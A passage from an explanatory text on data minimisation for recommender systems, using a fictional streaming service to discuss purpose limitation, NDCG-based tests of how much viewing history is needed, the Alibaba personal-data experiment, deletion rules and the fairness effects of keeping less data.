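A weakness of purpose limitation is that the company writes the purpose. In 2021 Belgium's regulator found that a school had broken the rule by emailing parents with all their addresses visible, because informing the parents did not require sharing their addresses. Biega and Finck wonder whether the school could have avoided the violation by adding "networking between parents" to its stated purpose. They conclude that specifying a purpose is largely "an exercise in skilled legal drafting" and does not by itself prevent profiling or personalisation.

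Regulators have had some success in challenging purposes that are too broad. In 2014 the Dutch authority ordered Google to stop processing data for "the provision of the Google service", which it considered too vague. The Working Party also warned companies not to use a broad overall purpose to justify processing that is only remotely related.

A precise purpose is harder to challenge, but it justifies collecting and using less data. A company that wants dates of birth could announce astrological recommendations, but that purpose would not justify collecting contact lists. The company would also have to justify any later use of the dates for something else. For this reason, Biega and Finck regard the requirement that later uses be compatible with the original purpose as a much stronger practical constraint than the duty to specify a purpose. A company could try to avoid the compatibility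 requirement by listing every use it might want one day, but data that no current function needs would still fail the necessity test.

A company can also claim that its business model makes the data necessary. In 2021 Ireland's data protection commissioner, Helen Dixon, accepted a version of this argument, calling behavioural advertising "the core of the bargain" between Facebook and its users, as Verfassungsblog (2021) reported. In January 2023 she ruled that Meta could not rely on its contract for personalised advertising, largely because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, forced the decision. The EU court set its "objectively indispensable" test six months later.

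Enforcement is the weaker point. Biega and Finck write that outsiders have almost no way to check whether a company's stated purposes match what it does. An inventory like Tarn's would help an auditor, but only if the company keeps it honestly.

A company can also get around the rule by adopting a model that uses more data and then saying that it needs more data for the same purpose. If Tarn's purpose were to predict what people will watch as accurately as possible, almost any extra event could count as necessary, because the models at Meta and TikTok's shop kept improving as their engineers lengthened the histories. Biega and Finck's suggestion of tying the purpose to a measure of quality could prevent this if Tarn also decides how good its recommendations need to be and tests how little data would achieve that.

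## Measuring how much data good recommendations need

Tarn's builders have ruled out precise location and contact lists because neither serves any of the app's purposes. Watch history clearly does, but they can't tell from the purpose alone whether the recommender needs fifty titles per person or five hundred. They can find out by withholding part of the history and measuring how much worse the recommendations get.

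### The test in four steps

The builders choose a measure of quality, remove some data, and compare the recommendations made with and without it. They should decide how large a loss in quality to accept before they see any results. Otherwise, anyone who wants to keep the data could pick a threshold that requires it.

The usual measure is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which scores a ranked list higher when the items a person wants are near the top. A wanted item in position *p* adds 1/log₂(*p* + 1) to the total, which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.50 in third. Dividing the total by the highest total any order could reach gives a score between 0 and 1.

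Suppose Tarn ranks three films for a viewer who wants to watch the thriller and the western, but not the comedy.

| Order on the screen | Credit earned | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Thriller, western, comedy | 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 | 1.63/1.63 = 1.00 |
| Thriller, comedy, western | 1 + 0.50 = 1.50 | 1.50/1.63 = 0.92 |
| Comedy, thriller, western | 0.63 + 0.50 = 1.13 | 1.13/1.63 = 0.69 |

Researchers often count only the top of a long list, so NDCG@10 covers the first ten places.

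Tarn can't ask everyone what they want to watch, so its builders hide a fifth of the titles each person has watched and treat those as the ones that person wants. The recommender sees the rest of the history and scores well if it ranks the hidden titles highly. This is an imperfect substitute for asking, because a viewer may never have scrolled far enough to find a comedy they would have loved.

The builders then repeat the test with shorter histories. Suppose they get these results:

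| Titles kept per person | NDCG | Share of full quality |
|---|---|---|
| All (260 on average) | 0.300 | 100% |
| 200 | 0.298 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 0.295 | 98.3% |
| 50 | 0.291 | 97.0% |
| 10 | 0.270 | 90.0% |

If Tarn requires 98% of full quality, the smallest of these five options that is enough is 100 titles per person. It would need 200 for 99% and only 50 for 95%.

The same test works for other kinds of data, with two precautions. Tarn uses age and gender only for new users, so the builders should measure the loss among new users, because an average over all users would hide it. They should also retrain the model without age and gender. A model that has learned to rely on a piece of information may do badly when it is removed, even if a model trained without it would do well.

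### Minimising on average or for every person

*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to turn the legal rule into a test of this kind. It offers two definitions, and in both, *k* is the smallest number of items that a recommender can use from every person's record without losing more than a chosen amount of quality, λ.

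- **Global data minimisation:** the average loss across all users is no more than λ.
- **Per-user data minimisation:** no single user's loss is more than λ.

Suppose Tarn has four users and λ is 0.02. With 50 titles each, two users lose nothing, one loses 0.01 of NDCG and the other loses 0.07. The average loss is 0.02, so 50 titles are enough under the global definition but not under the per-user definition. To meet the per-user definition, Tarn would have to use more data from all four people to help one of them.

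Biega and colleagues tried this on about 2,500 MovieLens users who had each rated at least 45 films. They trained the recommenders on all the ratings from 70% of the users. For the other 30%, they hid some of each user's ratings for testing and gave the recommenders only 1, 3, 7, 15 or 100 of the rest.

The researchers compared two methods. The neighbour method predicts a person's rating of a film from the ratings of the 30 most similar users who rated it. Matrix factorisation gives each person and each film a list of 30 numbers, much like Hu and colleagues' television recommender. It also adjusts for films that most people rate highly and for people who rate generously. The table shows the results when they chose the ratings at random. "Error" is the root-mean-square error, a typical gap in stars between the predicted and actual ratings.

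| Ratings used | Neighbour method, NDCG@10 | Neighbour method, error | Matrix factorisation, NDCG@10 | Matrix factorisation, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.681 | 1.062 | 0.793 | 0.876 |
| 7 | 0.743 | 1.013 | 0.794 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 0.762 | 0.963 | 0.793 | 0.828 |
| All available | 0.777 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.818 |

When the researchers withheld about 90% of an average person's ratings, leaving seven, the error of matrix factorisation rose by only 0.025 stars. The neighbour method lost more and needed 15 ratings to keep 98% of its NDCG.

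The matrix factorisation results are limited evidence that good recommendations need little data. The method's NDCG was the same with one rating as with all of them, probably because it could order the films quite well by how much people in general liked them. When Biega and colleagues removed the adjustments for popular films and generous raters, withholding data did more damage. The error in stars is also easy to keep low, because 61% of all ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4, so a guess in that range is seldom far wrong.

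The researchers regarded a cut as feasible if the loss was small or not statistically significant. Relying on significance is risky because it depends on the size of the test. They measured losses on roughly 750 people, and in one version of the test a fall in NDCG from 0.777 to 0.767 was not significant. The same fall would almost certainly be significant on a service with a million users. A company that relied on significance alone could make more data look unnecessary by running a smaller test.

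A second dataset, of Google ratings of places, showed similar trends, except that the two methods were about equally robust to having less data. On both datasets, some individuals had substantial losses even when the average loss was small, which makes the per-user definition much harder to satisfy.

These results also depend on the full records of the other 70% of users. Biega and colleagues suggest that a company might gather such records itself or obtain them from a market without minimisation rules. Their experiment shows that a service can use little data from some people once it has plenty from others, but not what would happen if everyone's record were short.

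Shorter records also protected people's identities less than one might expect. The researchers counted the fewest ratings needed to distinguish a person's record from everyone else's. The average was 1.55 when records held up to 100 ratings, and 2.02 when they held three chosen at random. An attacker would need to know more than this to pick someone out of Tarn's million users, but shortening a history doesn't make it anonymous. The main benefit is that a successful match reveals less. For example, someone who identifies a three-film record from two of the films learns only one more.

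### Letting the amount vary between people

People with wide-ranging tastes may need longer histories than people who watch one kind of film. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, therefore fixed the quality that each person should get and let the amount of data vary. They measure quality with the performance retention ratio:

performance retention ratio = quality with the reduced history ÷ quality with the full history

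For each person, they look for the smallest part of the history that keeps this ratio at or above a chosen threshold. Trying every possible part is out of the question, since a history of 200 films has about 10⁶⁰ of them. Their method, greedy removal, instead takes out one film at a time:

1. Start with the full history.
2. Try removing each film in turn and measure the quality that remains.
3. Permanently remove the film whose absence does the least harm, provided the ratio stays at or above the threshold.
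4. Repeat until no film can go.

Suppose a Tarn user has watched four films, recommendations based on all four have a quality of 0.400, and the threshold is 98%. Quality must then be at least 0.392.

| Film to remove | Quality left, round 1 | Quality left, round 2 | Quality left, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.399** | gone | gone |
| B | 0.385 | 0.383 | 0.371 |
| C | 0.396 | **0.394** | gone |
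| D | 0.376 | 0.374 | 0.360 |

The method removes film A in the first round and film C in the next. Removing either remaining film would lower the quality below 0.392, so the method stops and keeps half the history. It may miss a smaller set that a different order of removals would have found.

The researchers used three public datasets: film ratings from Netflix (463,435 users) and MovieLens (160,770 users), and the Million Song Dataset, which records what 571,355 people listened to. They converted the ratings to implicit feedback by counting only high ones as interactions.

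They also used two recommenders, EASE and ItemKNN. Both store a table of how strongly each item is linked to every other item, and score a film by adding up its links to everything in a person's history. ItemKNN calculates each link separately, while EASE calculates them all together so that they predict people's choices as well as possible. EASE is simple, but it has outperformed more complicated models on several datasets.

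The table shows how much of the total history remained after greedy removal.

| Dataset | EASE, 98% of quality | EASE, 100% of quality | ItemKNN, 98% of quality | ItemKNN, 100% of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 49.3% | 98.5% | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| MovieLens | 60.8% | 98.7% | 22.6% | 99.9% |
| Million Song | 67.3% | 97.8% | 49.1% | 88.2% |

With EASE on the Netflix data, keeping 98% of the quality required about half the history, and keeping all of it required nearly the whole history. At those rates, someone with 200 films would keep about 99 of them under the lower threshold and 197 under the higher one. The extra 98 films preserve the last 2% of quality. Whether they are "necessary" in the legal sense depends on who set the threshold and cannot be determined from the data. Leysen and colleagues say necessity rests on "arguably arbitrary, technical choices", which also include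 the quality measure and the recommender.

The ratio compares each recommender only with itself, so a company could appear to need little data because it uses a poor recommender. ItemKNN needed less of the Netflix history than EASE to reach the 98% threshold, at just 30%. But its NDCG was only 0.324 with the full history, whereas EASE scored 0.375 with about half. Tarn's builders should compare the actual scores as well as the ratios, and ask whether a better model would give good enough recommendations from less data.

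The method could remove a larger share of longer histories. At a 99% threshold, EASE kept 78% of the history for Netflix users with fewer than 88 films, but 46% for those with between 352 and 439. It still kept more films from long histories, roughly 184 out of 400 compared with 31 out of 40. The share kept also differed a good deal among people with histories of similar length, perhaps because some have more varied tastes.

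### What the retention test leaves out

Each person had too few hidden films for Leysen and colleagues to judge that person's recommendations, so they used the recommender's own output as the truth. They gave the most credit to the item ranked first using the full history, less to the next one, and none to items below a certain place. By this measure, no reduced history can do better than the full one. A 100% threshold in effect requires the reduced history to reproduce the top of the same list in the same order, which helps explain why almost no data could be removed when the recommender was EASE.

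The 98.5% figure is better understood as the data needed to repeat EASE's own rankings than as the data its users need, because a person might be just as happy with a slightly different list. When the researchers checked the shortened histories against films that people had watched, EASE's results were close to the 98% target on average. However, one of the simpler methods of shortening histories raised ItemKNN's NDCG on the Netflix data from 0.324 to 0.327, so some of the removed films had been making the recommendations slightly worse.

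The test also covers only inference data. Both recommenders had already learned from the full histories of hundreds of thousands of other people, and the study doesn't show how far a company could cut that training data.

Greedy removal requires the full history, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to collect less. Tarn could use it to choose which records to delete or keep out of the recommender, but only after collecting them. Tarn might instead run the test on volunteers and set one limit for everyone else, but it would then lose the advantage of tailoring the amount of data to each person.

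The method also takes a lot of computing. For Netflix users with between 176 and 263 films, it needed about 16,000 rankings per person at the 99% threshold. At that rate, Tarn would need 16 billion rankings for its million users, and would have to redo many of them as people watched more films. EASE produces each ranking quickly, but a large sequence model would take much more computing.

NDCG measures only accuracy. Someone who watches thrillers all week and an opera once a month could lose the operas from their history with little effect on the score. Leysen and colleagues point out that variety and pleasant surprises also matter in recommendations, and a history long enough for accuracy may be too short for those.

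### Withholding all personal data at Alibaba

Tests on old records can't show how people would react to worse recommendations. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports a live experiment on 555,800 customers of Alibaba's shopping platform on an ordinary day in the summer of 2019. For a randomly chosen half, the homepage recommender could not use any personal data, including demographic details and past browsing, clicks and purchases. It recommended popular products instead.

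Customers in that group clicked on 1.1% of the products they saw on the homepage, compared with 4.5% in the other group. Homepage sales fell by 81%. According to CKGSB (2024), the Beijing business school where Sun works, the number of different products recommended dropped from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 took up 90% of the places.

CKGSB reports that small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their homepage sales and leading sellers lost 79%. This supports the argument that personalisation helps small producers, but the leading sellers' loss was also very large. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary from Sun's other university, states that large merchants were not significantly affected, which is hard to reconcile with a 79% loss. Among customers, browsing and purchases fell most for women, newer users and people from smaller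 cities and towns.

Three of the study's five authors worked at Alibaba, which has an interest in showing that personal data is valuable. Still, a fall of this size in a randomised experiment is strong evidence that personalisation made the homepage more relevant to its visitors. The fall's effect on the shop as a whole is less clear.

Customers may have moved to search, which was still available and which the experiment left unchanged. In *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues measured both recommendations and search in the same experiment. The last column below combines their figures.

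| | Homepage | Search | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products viewed | −33% | +7% | −13% |
| Clicks | −84% | +6% | −40% |
| Orders | −86% | +7% | −9% |
| Sales | −81% | +6% | −5% |

The combined fall in sales is much smaller because customers with personalised recommendations spent nearly seven times as much through search as through the homepage. A 6% rise in search sales therefore made up for about half of the homepage's loss.

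Even the 5% figure is uncertain. The rise in search sales was significant only at the 10% level. If the errors in the two sales estimates are independent, the combined change could plausibly range from an 11% fall to a 1% rise. The fall in orders is more certain, between 7% and 11%. Neither total includes purchases customers made by other routes, such as going directly to a shop's page.

The experiment compared a recommender that used all the available data with one that used no personal data, so it can't show how customers would have responded if Alibaba had kept, for instance, only their last ten clicks. The version without personal data was also crude. It ranked products by popularity alone, and it more than quadrupled the amount of furniture and groceries on the average customer's homepage while cutting clothes by 91%.

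The experiment measures the immediate loss caused by removing personal data from a system designed around it. It probably overstates the loss to a service designed to work without that data. A company that had to do without personal data permanently would probably build a better system, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that platforms might redesign their pages and algorithms in the long run. However, a single day is too short to show whether some customers would eventually have left for another shop.

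The lower click rate suggests that people found the popular products less interesting. They also had to work harder to find what they wanted. Customers shown fewer products from their favourite category viewed 10% more products from it through search, and typed longer, more specific queries. Saving people that effort is a benefit of personalisation.

But lower sales do not necessarily mean that customers were worse off. They may have bought the same thing the next day, or later been glad that they hadn't bought it. Yuan and colleagues also found that recommendations can create demand. Customers who saw many more groceries and pieces of furniture on the homepage then viewed 26% more of them through search, including customers who had shown little interest in them before. This suggests that some purchases reflect what the shop chose to display as well as what people came for. The experiment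 also did not measure the value of the privacy that customers gained.

### Reconciling these results with the gains from longer histories

Engineers at Meta, LinkedIn and Douyin found that longer user histories kept improving their recommenders, while Leysen and colleagues could discard half of the Netflix data with little loss in recommendation quality. These findings are compatible, mainly because the researchers considered very different losses important.

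For Meta's PRISM system, Wu and colleagues found that adding a history of 240 events reduced prediction error by 0.17%. On the curve they fitted, a team willing to give up 0.10 percentage points of that improvement would need only about 36 events, or 15% of the history. A team willing to give up just 0.03 points, the smallest change that Meta's engineers regard as significant, would need about 158 events, or 66%. The same results could therefore support a claim that most of the history is unnecessary or that most of it is needed, depending on how much of the improvement a team will give up.

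A 2% loss of NDCG can't be converted directly into a change in prediction error, but Meta's standard is clearly much the stricter of the two. The company has good commercial reasons for this, since Xiong and colleagues found that even tiny reductions in error affect its revenue. Few users would notice such a change in their own recommendations.

The models also differ. EASE and ItemKNN add up the links from each film and ignore the order in which a person watched them, so they can't detect a recent move from horror to comedy. Large sequence models can, and deeper ones benefit more from long histories. Within the Leysen study, too, the better recommender needed more data to keep 98% of its quality. A large sequence model might therefore lose more quality from the same cut in data, so half of a history may not be enough for LinkedIn or TikTok even though it was enough for EASE.

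Wu and colleagues, on the other hand, shortened each person's history by dropping the oldest events, whether or not they were informative. Greedy removal looks for the records that matter least. A test that drops the oldest events may therefore overstate how many records a recommender needs.

Some of the evidence for long histories also compares different people. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) reports that a new model improved predictions by 18.2% for registered users, who had about 1,200 past events each, and by 13.3% for anonymous users, who had about 550. The paper attributes the difference to the longer histories. But people who register may also be more regular customers with more predictable habits, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Even if the longer histories account for the whole difference, registered users had more than twice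 as much history but a gain only about 1.4 times as large.

The Alibaba study compared full records with none, so its result is compatible with both sets of findings. It gives Tarn no reason to prefer 260 titles to 100.

To choose between those, Tarn's builders need a threshold that reflects their purpose of helping people find films they will finish. They could randomly assign people to groups that get recommendations based on 50, 100 or 200 titles for a few months, then check whether those with shorter histories take longer to choose a film, abandon more films or cancel more often. The groups must be large enough to reveal any loss that Tarn would care about, and whoever sets the threshold should not have a target for viewing hours. If people do just as well with 100 titles, Tarn will find it hard to argue that its recommender needs the other 160.

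## Deciding what not to collect and what to delete

Once Tarn's builders know how much data good recommendations need, they can limit what they hold at four points. They can choose not to collect a kind of data at all, collect it in a coarser form, stop collecting it once they have enough, or delete it after a set time. Limiting data early leaves them less to protect, but they have to decide before they know how useful the data would have been.

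In *Towards Minimal Necessary Data*, Larson, Zito and colleagues (2017) propose that if two recommenders are equally effective, the one that needs less user data is better. They want researchers to test routinely how accuracy depends on the amount of training data, and add that recommenders needing less data also train faster and help with the cold-start problem. However, the principle only helps choose between equally effective recommenders. At Meta and LinkedIn, longer histories made predictions slightly better, so someone still had to decide whether the improvement justified using more data.

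### Never collecting the data

Nobody can steal, subpoena or reuse data that Tarn never collected, and users don't have to trust a promise to delete it. The drawback is that the builders can't measure how valuable that data would have been.

*Data minimization*, PANELFIT's guidance page on EU data protection law, describes a tool that Norway's tax administration built to find errors in tax returns. The developers tested 500 variables and used only 30 in the final model. PANELFIT thinks the developers could probably have collected far less by selecting the variables better at the start, though they may have needed the test to find out which 30 mattered. Tarn could test a new kind of data on a few thousand volunteers and delete it if it doesn't help.

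Not collecting a trait can also make unfairness harder to detect. *Fairness Implications of Data Minimization in Deep Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Sonboli and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier audit of a health recommender that didn't use sensitive attributes. The recommender stayed accurate, but the auditors couldn't check whether it worked equally well for different groups. A company that never asks for a trait may still infer it from other data.

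### Collecting it in a coarser form

PANELFIT also advises companies to limit how precise their data is and how often they collect it. Tarn could record a user's city instead of their coordinates, or an age band instead of a date of birth.

Storing an age band instead of a date of birth can make people much harder to identify. Suppose 500 Tarn users live in one district, with ages spread evenly over 60 years. There are about 21,900 possible dates of birth, so someone who knows a user's district and date of birth can expect to find only that user. A ten-year age band would leave about 83 candidates.

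But several coarse facts together may still identify someone, as a district and a television model did in the earlier example. Frequent recording also adds detail, since an hourly log of someone's city shows when they travel. The phone should round coordinates before sending them. If Tarn's server does the rounding, the exact coordinates may remain in a log or a backup.

### Stopping once there is enough

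A learning curve shows how accuracy changes as a model gets more training data. PANELFIT recommends starting with a small amount, watching the curve and adding more only if it seems necessary. However, it is hard to know how much the next batch will improve accuracy before collecting it.

Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, developed a method that makes this prediction during collection. It repeats four steps:

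1. Collect a small batch of ratings at random.
2. Train the recommender on samples of different sizes from everything collected so far, and measure each version's error on ratings set aside for testing.
3. Fit a curve to the results.
4. Stop if the curve predicts that further ratings will reduce the error by less than a chosen amount each.

Learning curves tend to have three stretches. The error is high with very little data, falls steadily as data accumulates, and then levels off. A single curve fitted to all three stretches tends to extend the steep part too far, so Shanmugam and colleagues fit the formula error = *a* × *n*^−*b* separately to each one. Here *n* is the number of ratings, and a larger *b* means a steeper fall.

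This invented example for Tarn sets the error for 10,000 viewing histories to 1. Tarn has decided to stop collecting histories when another 10,000 would reduce the error by less than 0.005. The last column comes from a single curve fitted to the first four rows.

| Histories used | Error | Actual reduction per 10,000 added | Reduction the single curve predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.000 | – | – |
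| 20,000 | 0.933 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 40,000 | 0.871 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 80,000 | 0.812 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 160,000 | 0.790 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 320,000 | 0.780 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Tarn should stop at 80,000 histories, because the next 80,000 reduce the error by only 0.003 per 10,000. A builder relying on the single curve would expect a reduction of 0.007 and keep collecting until 160,000. Collecting in smaller batches would reveal the flattening sooner.

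Shanmugam and colleagues found the same problem in real data. In one test on Google ratings of businesses, the rule was to stop collecting when 100,000 more ratings would reduce the squared error by less than about 0.02. The right stopping point, calculated afterwards from all the data, was 42% of the available ratings. Their method stopped at 41% on average, while using the usual single curve led to stopping at 62%. Using another type of curve led to stopping too early, at 25%. Estimates were less reliable for smaller datasets.

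The method treats every rating as equally sensitive, and the company must still choose the threshold and the model. A redesigned model may need a new stopping point. Tarn's catalogue also changes, so in practice Tarn would keep a fixed number of histories and replace old ones with new ones.

Asking only for the most informative ratings might let a company stop collecting sooner. Shanmugam and colleagues tried two methods that make several predictions of each missing rating and request the ratings on which the predictions differ most. These methods often needed less data, but they took a large share of it from a few users and worked less well when the initial data left out some users or items. The researchers recommend collecting at random instead.

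### Deleting after a set time

A deletion date limits how much data a thief can take, and an auditor can check whether the company keeps to it. The company can set one without predicting what each record is worth. *I'm not convinced that they don't collect more than is necessary* (Sharma, Kyi and colleagues, 2024) cites Google, which in 2020 began deleting new users' web activity by default after 3 or 18 months.

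However, the same time limit leaves Tarn with very different amounts of data on light and heavy viewers. With a one-year limit, it would hold 240 titles for someone who watches 20 a month and 12 for someone who watches one a month. A cap of 100 titles would instead keep five months of the heavy viewer's history and more than eight years of the light viewer's. Tarn can apply both limits, but its recommendations for the light viewer will then depend on 12 titles.

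Deletion also fails if Tarn forgets the copies in its training data or the guesses it has drawn from the deleted records.

### Choosing which records to keep

If Tarn keeps only some of each person's history, it needs a rule for choosing which records to keep. Leysen and colleagues compared simple rules with greedy removal, a search that removes one film at a time. The table covers the Netflix users with the longest histories in their comparison (352 to 439 films) and a target of 99% of full quality. "Rankings" is the number of times the recommender had to run for each person.

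| Rule | EASE, share kept | EASE, rankings | ItemKNN, share kept | ItemKNN, rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95% | 373 | 75% | 294 |
| Most popular films first | 87% | 341 | 75% | 295 |
| Films closest to the person's overall taste first | 85% | 336 | 69% | 273 |
| Greedy removal | 46% | 60,783 | 19% | 74,331 |

With EASE, greedy removal keeps less than half as much of the history as the random rule but takes about 160 times as much computing. A search that uses more computing isn't always better, though. One that built up each history from nothing needed six times as many rankings as greedy removal with EASE and still kept 88% of the history.

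The simple rules took little computation but removed little data, at least with EASE. A single limit for everyone would take even less computation, because Tarn would not need to run the recommender again for each person.

In *Legal but Unfair*, Bufi, Paparella and colleagues (2025) tested keeping the most recent records, which Leysen and colleagues didn't. Their conditions were also harsher: they assumed that 70% of users had refused to have their data stored, and trained five kinds of recommender only on shortened records from the other 30% (750 people). This setup is closer to a service where everyone's record is short than the earlier experiment by Biega and colleagues, whose recommenders had learned from many full records.

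The losses were much larger. On MovieLens, limiting each person to 100 ratings chosen at random reduced EASE's NDCG by 25%. Keeping the 100 most recent reduced it by 19%, and keeping those for the 100 most-rated films reduced it by only 3%. With a limit of 15 ratings, the losses were 66%, 63% and 24%, respectively.

Some of this loss may come from the test itself. If the recommender can suggest a film that the rule removed from someone's record, the suggestion counts as a miss even though the person chose to watch it. Keeping the popular films would avoid many of these misses.

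On a second dataset, Ambar, a limit of 100 records per user made little difference to most of the recommenders. But the limit removed very little data, because half of the users had 74 records or fewer and only 70% of those records were available for training.

### Why fewer records may not mean less exposure

The number of records is a poor measure of how much they reveal, because obscure films identify people much better than hits do. If people choose films independently, three films that 1% of users have watched identify someone about as well as 20 hits that half of all users have watched.

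A search for the smallest sufficient history may keep the records that reveal the most. Suppose someone has watched 40 comedies and two documentaries about bankruptcy. The search can remove the fortieth comedy because it barely changes the recommendations, but it would keep the documentaries because they show an unusual interest. Tarn would end up with a much shorter history that still suggested money trouble.

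*The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024) found evidence of a similar problem outside recommenders when it tested several ways of shrinking datasets. On images of handwritten digits, the risk of re-identification stayed high even after the researchers had removed most of the data. Attackers could still reconstruct a good deal from the smallest versions. The paper describes "a fundamental misalignment between the goals of data minimization and the actual privacy goals". A viewing history is very different from an image, so these results don't show how large the risk would be at Tarn.

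Accuracy and privacy don't always conflict. When Leysen and colleagues kept the most popular films first, EASE needed 87% of the history to reach its target, compared with 99% when they kept the least popular first. The popular films were more useful to the recommender and are also less identifying. But a service that keeps only popular films will probably get worse at recommending obscure ones.

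Tarn should therefore check what a shortened history reveals as well as how long it is. It could drop any title that fewer than 100 users have watched, or use risk scores like those of He and colleagues to find the most exposed records. It would then have to measure recommendation quality again, because removing those records may reduce quality more than removing the same number at random.

### Equal limits and unequal service

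A limit that works well on average may give some groups worse recommendations than others. Bufi and colleagues measured this by comparing average NDCG between men and women on MovieLens and between users from different continents on Ambar. They concluded that minimisation generally makes recommendations fairer to users, mainly because everyone's recommendations get worse. Their figures for EASE on MovieLens illustrate this. The last column divides the gap between men and women by overall NDCG.

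| Ratings kept per person | NDCG | Gap between men and women | Gap as a share of NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.337 | 0.052 | 15% |
| 100 at random | 0.254 | 0.032 | 13% |
| 15 at random | 0.115 | 0.014 | 12% |
| 100 for the most-rated films | 0.325 | 0.065 | 20% |
| 15 for the most-rated films | 0.257 | 0.049 | 19% |

Keeping 15 random ratings cut the gap by almost three quarters, but it also removed most of the recommendation quality, so the gap barely changed relative to the quality that remained. The rule that best preserved accuracy widened the gap. Other rules sometimes worsened both quality and the gap. For example, when the researchers kept each Ambar user's 15 lowest-rated items, EASE's NDCG halved and the gap between continents more than doubled.

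Li and colleagues simulated a service that starts with 5% of the available MovieLens data and asks each of 5,536 users about 20 films at a time. The service chose the films at random, by popularity, by how much it expected the user to like them, or by mixing those it expected the user to like most and least. They then trained three kinds of recommender on the answers.

The gaps in quality grew as the service collected more data, whichever rule it used. After five rounds with the recommender LightGCN, the difference in NDCG between men and women was 0.034 when the service asked random questions and 0.085 when it asked about popular films. The differences between users over and under 45 were 0.040 and 0.078. Random questions produced the smallest gaps but also less accurate recommendations.

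The two studies found much the same pattern, although they seem to disagree about whether minimisation helps or harms fairness. As recommendations improve, some people benefit more than others, so the gap between them grows. Cutting data tends to narrow that gap because the people who benefited most also lose the most.

Neither study shows which group got worse recommendations, because both report only the size of the gap. In Li and colleagues' data, women and people over 45 were the smaller groups and had shorter histories on average (156 ratings for women and 185 for men, for example). That could plausibly make their recommendations worse, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

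Keeping less data can also hurt film-makers and other suppliers. Bufi and colleagues used MovieLens data to measure how evenly films from four periods appeared in people's top ten recommendations. When they kept only the 15 most-rated films from each person's record, the EASE algorithm's recommendations became 61% more uneven.

These results mean Tarn has to choose between setting the same data limit for every viewer and giving every viewer equally good recommendations. Suppose one viewer gets good recommendations from 30 titles, while another, with more unusual tastes, needs 150. With a limit of 100, Tarn would keep 70 more titles than it needs for the first viewer and still give the second viewer worse recommendations. To serve both equally well, it would have to hold five times as much data about the second viewer, whose unusual tastes already make them easier to identify.

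One remedy is to choose a less damaging rule for which data to keep. Bufi and colleagues favour keeping the items each person rated highest. With 100 ratings per person on MovieLens, this reduced EASE's NDCG by 12%, but it slightly narrowed the gap between men and women and hardly changed the balance between periods. Shanmugam and colleagues recommend checking the effect on individual users, and point out that fair results sometimes require more data about a group. They also think some people would be willing to share more in return for better recommendations.

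In their experiments, however, predictions got worse for about 20% of users as the system collected more data, perhaps because the extra data didn't represent those users or because each person had too few test ratings for a reliable measurement. Tarn could offer a longer history as an option, show people the difference it makes and let them switch back.

### What users said about minimisation

Sharma and colleagues showed 25 search engine users in the EU and UK a short video about data minimisation and interviewed them about what data they thought a service needed. They then asked 10 experts to assess the users' ideas.

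The users' answers depended heavily on the type of data. They rated how long a search engine needed to store each type to give good results, from 1 (not at all) through 2 (a few days) to 6 (indefinitely). The average was 1.77 for financial searches and 2.16 for both political and medical ones. Users thought it was more useful to store location, behaviour and entertainment searches. Many users would share their city or country but not their exact position, and one had set her home address in Google Maps to her neighbour's.

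People were also more willing to let a search engine keep their medical searches to improve results for others, such as those looking up the symptoms of a rare disease, than to improve their own results. Some saw their data as payment for a free service.

The participants sketched five designs:

- Settings for each type of data, with a slider for how much to keep and for how long. Most of the experts thought this was practical.
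- Alerts when a company collects more than it needs. The experts liked the idea but doubted that software could detect this, partly because there is no agreed measure of what is necessary.
- Separate searches for oneself and for other people. Most of the experts thought this could make privacy worse.
- A mode that stores nothing, which the search engine offers when it detects a sensitive word. Most of the experts supported this and considered it easy to build.
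- Rewards for sharing data. The experts said this gives people more control but doesn't reduce unnecessary collection.

One of the experts who objected to separate searches explained that a parent who marked searches as a child's would be labelling the child's data for the company, which could build a profile of the child over many years. A children's profile at Tarn would create the same risk. The woman who plays cartoons for her niece on Saturdays would be better off with a button that keeps the evening's viewing out of her history.

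This was a small study of search engines with well-educated participants, so the averages may not apply to film viewers. The participants also judged what a search engine needed without seeing how their results would change, so their answers are better evidence of what people consider acceptable than of what a recommender needs. Tarn should still offer controls, but many people will never open them, so it also needs protective default settings.

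### Tarn's decisions

Tarn's builders combine this evidence with their earlier work on purpose and risk. They assume the live test confirms the limit of 100 titles.

| Kind of data | Decision | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Watch history | Limit and delete | The recommender uses the latest 100 titles, none more than a year old. Tarn records the day of viewing, not the minute. |
| Ratings | Collect only if offered | Users can keep their own list for as long as they like. The recommender uses only ratings of titles in the current history. |
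| Age and gender | Stop collecting at sign-up | New users pick a few favourite titles instead. Volunteers can give an age band and gender for fairness checks, which Tarn stores separately. |
| Precise location | Never collect | None of Tarn's purposes needs it, and the phone no longer asks for permission. |
| Contact lists | Never collect | They contain data about people who never joined Tarn. |
| Messages to the chat assistant | Delete when the conversation ends | The assistant uses them to answer, and the recommender never receives them. |

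People with unusual tastes can choose a longer history, and anyone can pause recording. Tarn saves a viewer's place in a half-watched film only until they finish or remove it.

The builders train on a random sample of 80,000 histories, a size they chose from their learning curve. About 1,600 of these should come from the 2% of users who watch mainly in Estonian. The builders check the error for that group separately and add more of its histories if its recommendations are noticeably worse than other users'.

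They also delete the locations, contact lists and chat messages that the trial version has already collected, and ask the mapping company and the language model's supplier to delete their copies. They then retrain the recommender without the features that used friends' viewing or the mood of a message.

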